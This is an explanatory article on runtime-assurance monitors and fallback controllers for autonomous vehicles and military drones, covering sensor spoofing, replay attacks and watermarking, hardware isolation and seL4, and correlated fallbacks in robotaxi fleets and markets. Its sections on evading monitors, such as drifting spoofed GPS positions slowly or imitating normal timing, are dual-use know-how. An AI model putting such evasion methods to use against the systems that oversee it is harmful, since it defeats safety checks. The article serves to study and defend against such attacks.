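The set-valued monitor kept the network safe and left the primary controller in charge eight steps longer than the monitor that switched at the first disagreement. The last monitor used the same rule but applied it to the state at the start of its measurement window, without calculating how the state had changed since. By the time it reacted, the network had been overloaded for two steps. The second monitor follows current practice and withstood this attack, but it is not guaranteed to withstand others.

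The set-valued monitor lets the enemy force the fallback instead. Suppose the vehicle is 12 meters from the obstacle and the enemy makes one of the two distance sensors read 6. The monitor must treat 6 meters as possible, so it has to brake for as long as the attack lasts. This reduces the system's *availability*, the share of the time in which the primary controller is allowed to run. No monitor that relies on the same readings can prevent this without giving up some safety.

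Al-Eryani says the result turns an undetectable safety failure into a visible, limited loss of availability. This is a good trade for a radio network or a delivery robot, which can safely stay in the fallback. It is probably a worse one for a combat aircraft, because an enemy who can trigger a pull-up can force the jet out of cover.

### Noise, models and other limits

Real sensors have noise, so several nearby states always fit the readings. If the noise over the measurement window is at most *n*, the possible states can differ by up to

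D = 2n/γ,

where γ measures how strongly the remaining sensors respond to a change in the state after the removal of any 2q. The primary controller can do its job only if *D* fits between its normal operating range and the edge of the trigger set. In the simulated network, that gap was 0.1 and γ was 0.913, so the noise could be at most about 0.046. With more noise, the set-valued monitor could switch to the fallback when nothing was wrong.

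A small modeling error can also make the system look more secure than it is. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's equations from data, with an error of about 0.14 percent, the standard test indicated that the network could tolerate three false channels, when it could actually tolerate only one. The estimated equations lacked symmetries that an attacker could exploit in the real network. Excluding values of γ too small to be useful corrected the result.

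Attackers need an accurate model as well. If their model was wrong by 1 percent, the false readings usually didn't match those from uncompromised sensors, and the monitor detected 92 percent of the simulated attacks. It detected 76 percent when the model was wrong by 0.5 percent.

The main theorem assumes linear equations, noiseless readings and an enemy who attacks the same channels throughout. Aircraft meet none of these conditions exactly, so applying the theorem's numbers to them would be a guess. The central argument probably still applies, because it requires only that two situations produce the same readings but call for different actions.

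### Proposals that get a second chance

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a version of that argument without linear equations. They also identify a separate problem, which arises when the primary controller can keep trying. Suppose a statistical check wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe commands. If a learned planner proposes ten unsafe commands in turn and the errors are independent, the chance that the check approves at least one is

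1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of accepting each unsafe plan and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one in fifty tries is 92 percent. The planner does not have to be hostile, since many planners propose something else after a rejection. If the errors are not independent, the risk over ten tries can be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent.

The remedy is to calculate the whole set of safe commands before seeing any proposal. For the braking vehicle, this set would be a range of accelerations. If the range contains no unsafe value, the planner can't get one accepted by trying again. The guarantee then holds however the planner changes, even if an attacker replaces it. Wan and colleagues warn against waiving the check when the planner reports high confidence, because a hostile planner would always report it.

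Calculating the range requires the vehicle's state, so the remaining risk is that the estimate of that state is wrong. Engineers can easily misjudge this risk. If they estimate 13 independent quantities and each true value has a 95 percent chance of falling within its estimated bounds, the chance that all 13 do is only 51 percent.

The second result limits any monitor that has to decide between similar situations. Suppose holding speed is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let α be the probability that the monitor approves it in the dangerous situation and β the probability that it rejects it in the safe one. Let δ measure how different the observations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if the monitor can always distinguish them. Then

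α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The monitor approves the command in the safe situation with probability 1 − β. Since the observations differ by at most δ, the probability α that it approves the command in the dangerous situation is at least 1 − β − δ. If the observations are identical and the monitor may miss only 1 percent of dangers, it has to reject the command in at least 99 percent of safe situations. With δ = 0.5, it still has to reject the command in at least 49 percent.

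Collecting more data does not help if every available observation is identical in the two situations. Wan and colleagues give three ways to stay safe. Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by closing a road. The monitor can allow only commands that are safe in both situations. If no command is safe in both, it can use the fallback.

### Replayed readings and secret signals

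In a *replay attack*, an enemy records the sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back while the real system does something else. *DynaMark* (2025), which studies the controllers of industrial machine tools, shows that the usual statistical tests cannot distinguish a consistent replay from normal operation. A recording of an earlier, successful stop would also pass a model-compliance monitor's check if the vehicle was supposed to be making the same stop.

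*Dynamic watermarking* can expose the recording. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. The real vehicle responds to that signal, but a recording contains only responses to old ones. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the idea with a single quantity *y*:

y(next) = ay + b(u + e) + w.

Here *u* is the ordinary command, *e* is the watermark, *w* is noise, and *a* and *b* are known constants. The monitor predicts each reading, including the watermark's effect, and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The remainder should be no larger than ordinary noise. In a second test, the monitor doesn't subtract the watermark's effect, so the remainder should be larger by exactly the watermark's share. A replay fails the first test because the recording contains the old watermark instead of the new one.

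*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out that a stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes control worse, and suggests choosing the one that gives the best chance of detection for an acceptable loss of performance. On the braking vehicle, a watermark of up to 0.2 m/s² changes the speed by at most 0.1 m/s in half a second. If the watermark also disturbs the fallback's braking, the safety proof has to treat it like an outside push of the same size, which lowers the highest safe speed by about a tenth. A watermark a quarter as strong would lower that speed much less. But because averaging reduces noise slowly, the monitor would need about 16 times as many readings to detect it, and the vehicle might hit the obstacle before the monitor had collected them.

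Engineers can calculate the detection rate and the loss of performance less precisely for nonlinear systems than for linear ones, according to *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026). *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends watermarking to cameras. A learned model predicts how the images should change in response to the commands, and the monitor checks for the watermark in the camera's images.

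Watermarking does not detect every attack. An enemy who can read the commands as the controller sends them could simulate the right response. A constant error in the readings also goes undetected, as it does with a model-compliance monitor, because the readings still respond to the watermark as they should.

### False positions in the air

Satellite navigation is the sensor that enemies attack most openly. *Jamming* drowns out the satellites' weak signals with noise, while *spoofing* replaces them with counterfeit ones that make a receiver calculate a false position or time. Armies do this mainly to divert drones and missiles, but the signals also affect passing airliners. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* cites an estimate of around 900 affected flights a day. Ships are also affected. In spring 2026, more than 1,100 near the Strait of Hormuz reported GPS interference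 within 24 hours, according to RTÉ.

Spoofing can trigger a fallback on an airliner. If a false position places the aircraft close to high ground, its terrain warning system sounds an alert to pull up. The FAA's guidance on these false alarms says pilots must either ignore the warnings or follow the checklists and carry out the mandatory evasive maneuvers. A pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes silence the terrain warnings with an inhibit switch. F-16 pilots switched off their early warning systems because of the same loss of trust, but an enemy can now cause it deliberately or as a side effect.

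A 2024 spoofing workgroup, whose findings were published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, found that terrain warning systems still did not work correctly when the real signal returned after spoofing. The receiver could also look normal while it still held false data. Members of the workgroup feared that spoofing could undo decades of progress in preventing crashes into terrain.

Interference has contributed to fatal accidents. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny, Russia, received "pull up" warnings and failed twice to land in fog. It later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people aboard. Russian President Vladimir Putin said Russian air-defense missiles had caused the crash. Two navigation experts told Hunt that without the interference, the aircraft would probably have landed before it was hit.

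In May 2026, a medical flight hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing four people, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Funk (2026) reports in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that investigators have not yet determined the cause. The pilots had received a warning about the jamming, and experts said they should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight.

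Drones often have fewer backups. The US Department of the Interior (2026) warns that GPS interference can disable a drone's geofencing, obstacle avoidance and automatic return home, as well as its normal navigation. The first three are safety functions, so one attack can disable both the primary controller's navigation and the protection against its errors. The geofenced cargo drone described earlier would have this weakness if its monitor relied on GPS alone.

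### Cross-checks that an enemy cannot reach

A radio signal cannot directly falsify the readings of an inertial system, whose sensors are inside the aircraft, although the system's calculated position drifts over time. If the GPS position suddenly jumps by 10 kilometers and the inertial position does not, the GPS is almost certainly wrong. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the FAA tells pilots to look for such disagreements and for jumps in the time.

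This works only if the two systems stay separate. Many aircraft use GPS to correct the inertial system's drift, so a spoofed signal can corrupt both. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to switch off this correction where possible before spoofing reaches the aircraft. La Nación (2026) reports that when a Royal Air Force aircraft lost its satellite position, its pilots had to rely on an older, less precise system that runs alongside GPS. Britain's defense ministry said the aircraft's safety was not compromised.

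Other defenses are meant to detect or block false signals. Some antennas can filter out spoofed signals, and Europe's Galileo satellites now let receivers authenticate their data. Authentication does not rule out replay attacks, in which an attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them slightly late. The European Space Agency is developing JASPER, which would warn pilots about suspicious signals, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026). The monitor would still need another source of position, because a warning that GPS is false does not include the aircraft's true location.

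An enemy could also avoid detection by moving the false position no faster than the inertial system normally drifts. A typical airliner's system drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or half a meter per second. At that rate, the two systems would not disagree by more than their normal error, but the position could be 300 meters off after ten minutes.

Auto GCAS could face the same problem because it uses GPS and inertial data to place the jet on its map. This is an inference from the design, not a reported incident, and military receivers use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake. A false position could cause a pull-up over flat ground or prevent one in front of a mountain. A set-valued monitor would avoid the missed pull-up by assuming that the terrain might be 300 meters closer than the map shows. At 800 feet per second, the jet would then have to pull up about 1.2 seconds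 earlier, which would use most of the 1.5 seconds that pilots tolerate. A radar altimeter could narrow down the position by comparing the height of the ground below with the map, but it has to transmit, and an aircraft hiding from an enemy may want to avoid that.

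## How is the switching software protected from cyberattack?

An attacker who controls the computer that runs the monitor can stop the system from switching to the fallback without deceiving the sensors or finding a mistake in the safety proof. The proof still holds if an attacker hijacks the primary controller, but only if the intrusion stays there, so engineers have to keep it from spreading to the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback.

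*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) cites the Stuxnet worm as evidence that attacks on control systems happen. Stuxnet reprogrammed industrial controllers so that motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz cycled repeatedly through 1,410, 2 and 1,604 hertz. The operators' screens showed normal readings, and the worm may have gone unnoticed for months. In a separate attack, researchers at the University of Washington took over a car's electronics and could disable the brakes whatever the driver did.

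### Separate hardware

In early Simplex designs, the primary controller, the monitor and the fallback all ran on one computer, so a fault in its operating system could disable all three. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, moved the monitor, switching logic and fallback to a separate FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. They applied this design, System-Level Simplex, to an inverted pendulum and a heart pacemaker. The pendulum stayed upright when they deliberately caused faults in the primary controller and the operating system.

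The separate chip has to be correct, but it performs few tasks. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture*, Bak (2009) describes an industrial case study that used a model checker, a tool that searches a design's possible states for violations, to help create and verify the switching logic. Software then generated the hardware code from the verified design.

Protection depends as much on the wiring as on the chip. In Mohan and colleagues' pendulum, the sensors and the motor connect to the trusted chip, which passes the readings on to the primary computer and selects which command reaches the motor. If the readings went through the primary computer first, an intruder there could falsify them before they reached the monitor. A vehicle with no place to insert a chip between its computer and its actuators would need rebuilding to use this design.

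The chip itself could be attacked, but Mohan and colleagues argue that the trusted part can stay fixed because nearly all upgrades concern the primary controller. Manufacturers could even build that part as a permanent circuit that nobody can reprogram.

### Timing as an alarm

Control software does the same calculation in every cycle and takes almost the same time, so changes in timing can reveal malicious code. *Secure System Simplex*, Mohan and colleagues' extension of System-Level Simplex, uses the trusted chip to measure how long the primary controller's program runs and how often it starts. The chip switches to the fallback if the program takes too long, finishes too quickly or starts at the wrong moment. It also times the computer's idle periods, so malicious code cannot run unnoticed between cycles.

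In the pendulum test, one control calculation took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the chip accepted times of 4.6 to 5.7, so it could detect a disturbance within 5.7 microseconds. A monitor that tracked only the pendulum took 100 milliseconds to detect an attacker's attempt to knock the pendulum over. At 3.5 meters per second, the braking vehicle from the earlier examples would travel 35 centimeters in that time.

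The safety guarantee does not depend on this alarm, because the monitor still checks the physical state. That is fortunate, since the timing check has several weaknesses:

- An attacker may be able to imitate the normal timing.
- The test simulated an intrusion with a loop of extra arithmetic, not real malware.
- Traffic on the computer's shared data connection occasionally delayed a calculation well beyond its usual time, which could look like an intrusion.

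Mohan and colleagues expect purpose-built control computers to avoid such delays. They also assume that the software is simple and that engineers rarely update it, and never remotely. These assumptions fit a factory better than DARPA's AI pilots, which developers changed and flew again within hours. Engineers would have to recheck the expected timing after every change.

### Restarting before the attacker can do damage

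A third defense assumes that the attacker will get in. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes restarting the whole computer regularly and reloading clean software from read-only memory. Physical systems have inertia, so even an attacker with full control needs time to cause an accident, and the computer must restart before then.

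After each restart, the computer keeps its network and other outside connections closed while the fallback controls the vehicle. During this time, trusted software calculates when the next restart must happen and sends that time to an isolated hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per restart. The computer then opens its connections and starts the primary controller. Even an intruder who takes over the entire computer after this point cannot stop the timer.

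Suppose the next restart begins after a time δ and takes a time *T*. The actuators keep carrying out the last command they received while the computer restarts, so the attacker effectively has control for δ + *T*. The restart is early enough if three conditions hold:

1. Nothing the attacker can command during δ + *T* takes the vehicle out of the constraint set.
2. When the fallback then takes over, the vehicle stays in the constraint set during the recovery.
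3. The recovery ends in the safe set.

For the braking vehicle, the worst command is full acceleration. If τ = δ + *T*, the vehicle covers vτ + τ²/2 while the attacker is in control and then needs (v + τ)²/2 to stop. The conditions therefore reduce to

d ≥ v²/2 + 2vτ + τ².

The table uses the 0.39-second restart time that Abdi and colleagues measured on their controller, and an assumed protected period of 0.1 seconds.

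| Distance at 3.5 m/s | Longest safe time under attacker's control | Latest start of next restart | Share of time the primary controller runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.26 s | None is safe | 0% |
| 12 m | 0.76 s | 0.37 s | 43% |
| 20 m | 1.61 s | 1.22 s | 71% |
| 40 m | 3.29 s | 2.90 s | 86% |

At 8 meters, the attacker could make a collision unavoidable before a restart finished. The computer therefore stays in the protected period while the fallback brakes to below about 2.2 meters per second. The primary controller can run again only after that, and at first only for an instant.

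Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory helicopter mounted on a stand and on a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30 °C. The helicopter could go at most 1.23 seconds between restarts, and its primary controller was available 64.3 percent of the time. The warehouse could go up to 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) between restarts, and its primary controller was available 99.9 percent of the time.

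In the hardest test, an attacker took over as soon as each protected period ended and turned off the helicopter's fans. Restarting kept the helicopter from hitting the surface below, but it made no progress on its mission. A fast aircraft would have even less time to restart. A jet diving at 60 degrees and 800 feet per second would fall about 270 feet during a 0.39-second restart.

Restarting also leaves the original weakness in place, so the attacker can return the same way. Abdi and colleagues randomize the order and timing of tasks after each restart to make a repeat attack harder. If the calculated intervals are too short to be practical, engineers can restart at fixed intervals without the guarantee, but this can increase the risk of damage. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of causing damage in the first 20 seconds after a start and almost none later. Restarting every 20 seconds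 for 200 seconds gives the attacker ten such chances, which raises the risk to 65 percent. Fixed restarts help when most attacks need longer than one interval to succeed.

### The seL4 microkernel

Instead of using separate hardware or repeated restarts, engineers can prove that the operating system keeps programs apart. An operating system's *kernel* has full control of the computer and decides what every other program may do. A *microkernel* is a kernel with only the most basic functions, which makes it small enough to verify. The best-known verified microkernel is seL4.

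The seL4 project describes a chain of machine-checked proofs from a specification down to the instructions the processor runs:

- The kernel's C code does what the specification describes and nothing else.
- The machine code does what the C code describes, so engineers do not have to trust the compiler.
- A kernel that follows the specification isolates programs. Without permission, one program can't change another's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information.
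- The software that sets up the system gives each program only the permissions in the designer's description.

A vehicle could then run its primary controller in one compartment and its monitor and fallback in another. An intruder in the first compartment could not overwrite the second, a condition that VeriPhy's proof had to assume.

Not every property of seL4 has been proved for every processor. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs, finished the first correctness proof of a version of seL4 built for systems that mix critical and less critical real-time programs. The proof is for RISC-V processors. This version suits runtime assurance well because a fallback must get processor time when it needs it, whatever the primary controller is doing. In August, Proofcraft completed the isolation proof for 64-bit Arm processors. It is also extending the proofs to computers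 that run a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the first proof was finished in 2009. Developers have found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, and small ones in every class of code that the proofs leave out. This contrast is good evidence that the lack of defects in the verified code is due to the proofs and not just to careful programming.

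However, the original verification took about 20 person-years, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. At the same rate, verifying 500 lines of switching logic would take a little over one person-year, while verifying a million-line primary controller would take about 2,300.

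### Attacking a verified aircraft

DARPA tested verified software on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in 2012. The aircraft included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A *red team*, experts paid to attack the system, tried for six weeks to take over the quadcopter and failed, even though they had its source code and documentation.

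On Little Bird, the red team started inside the aircraft, with full control of a compartment that ran camera software on top of seL4. The team could crash that software but could not get out of the compartment to reach the flight controls. This test is the more relevant one for runtime assurance because it gave the attacker the untrusted part and checked whether the trusted part survived.

Still, a failed attack shows only that one team could not break in within the time it had. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) warns that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so a system that withstood human experts in the 2010s might not withstand an attacker today. A proof still holds against more capable attackers, as long as its assumptions hold.

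DARPA's later Cyber Assured Systems Engineering program (CASE) developed tools for finding security weaknesses in a system's design and adding filters, monitors and isolation before engineers build it. Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that by February 2025 the agency was urging the military to use its resilient software tools more. DARPA's current PROVERS program is meant to bring formal proof into ordinary software development. Under it, Proofcraft will extend the proof of the mixed-criticality kernel from RISC-V to 64-bit Arm.

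### Proofs written by AI

AI is quickly reducing the effort of writing proofs. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a small language model that users can run on their own computers proved 51.67 percent of 660 important seL4 theorems. The previous best was 27.06 percent, on a different selection of theorems. People had already stated and proved the theorems, and the model received the relevant definitions and earlier results, so the task was closer to maintaining a proof than to verifying a new kernel.

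Larger models have since completed whole projects. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the Signal messaging library's machine code.

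Neither project verified a vehicle's monitor, but there is no obvious reason the methods would not work on one. Claude can also write long proofs in Isabelle, the proof software used to verify seL4. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes a proof of more than 100,000 lines that Claude wrote in three weeks, although the subject was financial mathematics.

Nobody can read proofs of this length, so people have to trust the program that checks them and the statement of what they prove, either of which can be wrong. In August 2026, the developers of the proof checker Lean published two reports on *soundness bugs*, which can let a checker accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which lets users recheck a proof with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent under close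 human supervision. Independently built checkers are unlikely to all share the same bug.

The statement being proved is harder to check. The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on some 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to be proved. That is about three times the length of seL4's C code, and an error in those lines could make a correct proof useless.

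### What the proofs still take on trust

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where the kernel could still fail. The processor has to work as its model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines of startup code have to be correct, although the main proofs do not cover them. Some devices, such as network cards, can write directly to memory without going through the processor. The software that controls them needs its own verification, because such a device could overwrite the kernel.

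The proofs also do not cover information that leaks through timing. Such a leak does not let an intruder control the brakes, but it could matter if the monitor uses a secret watermark to detect replayed sensor readings.

Malicious code can also arrive through suppliers and updates. Abdi and colleagues assume that the stored software may have bugs but contains nothing malicious. If a supplier has hidden malicious code in it, every restart reloads that code. Read-only memory protects a clean copy, but engineers need some way to replace that copy when they find a bug, and an attacker might use the same route. Mohan and colleagues rely on trusted engineers to make updates in person. But Stuxnet apparently arrived on a USB stick, so keeping a machine off the internet is not enough.

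A monitor can also correctly enforce the wrong rule. Stuxnet damaged motors by switching them between very high and very low speeds. Mohan and colleagues point out that the monitor would have let these commands through if its designers had not included that pattern in the safety rule. For the same reason, the seL4 developers still test verified code to check whether the specification describes what they wanted.

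Even fully verified software can act on false sensor data. Restarting the computer would not help, because the clean software would receive the same false data. Abdi and colleagues therefore exclude sensor jamming from their guarantee.

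## What happens when many systems fall back at once?

Even if the monitor, switch and fallback all survive an attack, the safety proof covers only one vehicle. A commander with a hundred of them also needs to know how many might fall back at once.

Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1 percent chance of falling back during a mission. If these chances are independent, one drone drops out on average, and the probability of losing ten or more is about one in 13 million. But if all the drones depend on the same radio link and fall back only when it fails, there is a 1 percent chance of losing all 100. The average is still one drone per mission, so a planner who looked only at averages would miss the difference. Even if the shared link accounts for only a tenth of each drone's risk, the whole force drops out in one mission in 1,000.

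Every drone's safety proof may hold throughout such a failure. The fallbacks can also interfere with one another. A fixed-wing drone's safe end state might be to fly in a circle clear of obstacles, but if 100 identical drones head for the same circle at the same height, they become obstacles to one another.

### Different programmers, same mistakes

Identical monitors miss the same problems, so one remedy is to have several teams write different ones. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases.

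Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same place.

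Having several versions still helped. Based on the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, while a majority vote among three programs picked at random would have failed about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, compared with more than 600 under independence. These figures come from one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that they apply to others.

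Interest in the method has revived because language models make extra versions easy to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Driverless taxis that stopped together

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but when the software is uncertain, the car sends a remote employee a request for confirmation and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a surge in these requests created a backlog.

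For example, if the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars make 50, nobody waits long. If a blackout raises requests to 90 a minute, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait five minutes for an answer.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops were due to dark signals, and after over 96 percent of them the car drove on by itself.

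The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold, so the hotline was overloaded too.

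Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026). Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure" but gave no detailed cause. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought the taxis had probably lost contact with Baidu's computers. Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's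 Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that the taxis had then made a "safe stop". Many stopped in the middle of the road, and videos showed that other cars had run into some of them. Zhu said the taxis should have been able to pull over.

A fix for one shared cause may not help with the next. Waymo changed its software after the blackout, but its cars blocked San Francisco traffic again over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

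### Drone boats without a link

The US Navy had a similar failure during a test in August 2025, when a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour (Marine Link, *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX*, 2026). In tests that April, Starlink had already had trouble carrying enough data to control several vehicles at once. A link that works for one boat may therefore fail when the whole fleet uses it.

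Nobody was attacking the boats, but jamming could have the same effect. It also reaches many receivers at once, as the GPS interference near the Strait of Hormuz did.

These cases are good evidence that relying on a shared link or a shared group of operators can cause many vehicles to stop at once. They don't show how often this would happen in a war. The timing of a blackout is accidental, but an enemy would probably jam the link just before an attack. A stopped taxi is mostly an obstruction, while a drone boat that stops under fire is an easy target. Armed forces can prepare with backup links and more operators, as long as the backups don't fail for the same reason.

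### Trading systems that paused together

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9 percent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. Chilton (2010), a member of the US futures regulator, describes in the statement *Crash Cart* how one firm's algorithm sold 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion when buyers were already scarce.

Some firms' automated trading systems then shut down, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Stopping was a sensible fallback for each firm, but it removed buyers and sellers that the other firms needed. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 orders in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 percent away from the securities' earlier prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

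A large enough shock can set off different triggers at the same time. Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash* quotes the regulators' finding that many firms paused trading on different combinations of market signals.

The shutdowns were a reaction to the crash and did not start it. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records from the futures market, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash either and traded much as they had on the three previous days. The case is evidence that automatic protections can make a crisis worse, but not that automation causes crises.

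The flash crash carries over to weapons less directly than the taxi cases do. The firms were competitors, but they traded under common rules, and the exchanges canceled the most extreme trades afterward. The futures exchange also automatically paused trading for everyone for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Nobody can undo a missile strike or impose a pause on both sides of a battle.

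### When two fallbacks meet

When two hostile systems meet, one system's fallback may be the largest disturbance the other faces, and it may exceed the disturbance bound assumed in the other's safety proof.

Suppose an enemy vehicle closely follows the braking vehicle from the earlier examples, both moving at 3.5 m/s. The follower can also brake at 1 m/s², and its monitor needs half a second to react. Its designers assumed that the vehicle ahead would never slow by more than 0.2 m/s². Under that assumption, a gap of just over 3 centimeters is enough. But the leading vehicle's fallback brakes at 1 m/s², so the follower needs a gap of 1.75 meters. If the gap is any smaller, they collide, even though each side has a valid proof about its own vehicle.

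Engineers who build both vehicles can keep one vehicle's fallback from violating the other's assumptions by using assume-guarantee contracts, in which one vehicle guarantees what the other assumes. Opponents do not exchange such contracts, so nobody proves how their vehicles will behave together.

One system's fallback can also trigger another's. Suppose an armed drone's fallback is to return fire when its monitor detects an attack, and the monitor gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. If two such drones patrol opposite sides of a border, a false alarm in either can start an exchange of fire. The first drone fires by mistake, but the second is then really under attack, so its monitor correctly triggers the fallback. One pair would start an exchange about every 5,000 hours, and fifty pairs would start one about every 100 hours.

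### Why airliners can avoid each other

Collision avoidance systems on airliners handle the same problem by coordinating with each other. Each aircraft uses radio signals to measure the other's distance and altitude. If the two are getting too close, one system might instruct its pilots to climb and send a message over a data link to prevent the other from also selecting a climb. If both select the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes determines which one changes.

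Coordinated collision avoidance between aircraft works only if both crews comply. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, the collision avoidance system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

Opposing weapons lack both the link and a reason to trust it. An enemy could announce a climb and then descend.

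### Withdraw, hold or return fire

A fallback that is safe for the vehicle may still alarm an opponent, who sees only the movement and has to guess the reason.

| Fallback | What the opponent may conclude | If the alarm was false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | A retreat, or room being made for a strike | The area is unguarded for a while | The vehicle may survive, but the enemy gets the area |
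| Hold position | A fault, or preparation for an ambush | The mission pauses | The vehicle is an easy target |
| Return fire | An attack has begun | A fight starts by mistake | The attacker may be stopped |

When 100 drones turn back together, they look as if they were ordered to, whereas a single drone turning back looks like a breakdown. Even if the cause is a failed satellite link, an opponent might reasonably suspect that a commander is clearing the area before a missile strike.

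Withdrawing is probably the least provocative of the three options, but it rewards an enemy who triggers it deliberately. Returning fire avoids that problem but carries the greatest risk after a false alarm. It also suits runtime assurance poorly, because engineers cannot prove that shooting back will keep the vehicle safe unless they know how the enemy will respond.

### Could automatic fallbacks start a war?

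Some people fear a "flash war", named after the flash crash, in which fighting spreads before any commander understands how it began. The argument is that automatic systems react within seconds, and each reaction gives the other side real evidence of an attack. A shared cause, such as a software update or a solar storm, could set off many pairs of opposing systems at once.

Critics can reply that a battle is slower than a market. Missiles take time to arrive, weapons run out of ammunition, and governments decide which systems may fire without permission. No crew dies when an uncrewed vehicle is lost, which makes restraint easier. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

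This incident supports the critics when the fallback is to hold or withdraw, because leaders then have time to decide. It is no reason to trust fallbacks that return fire, since they would remove the human decision that prevented the strike.

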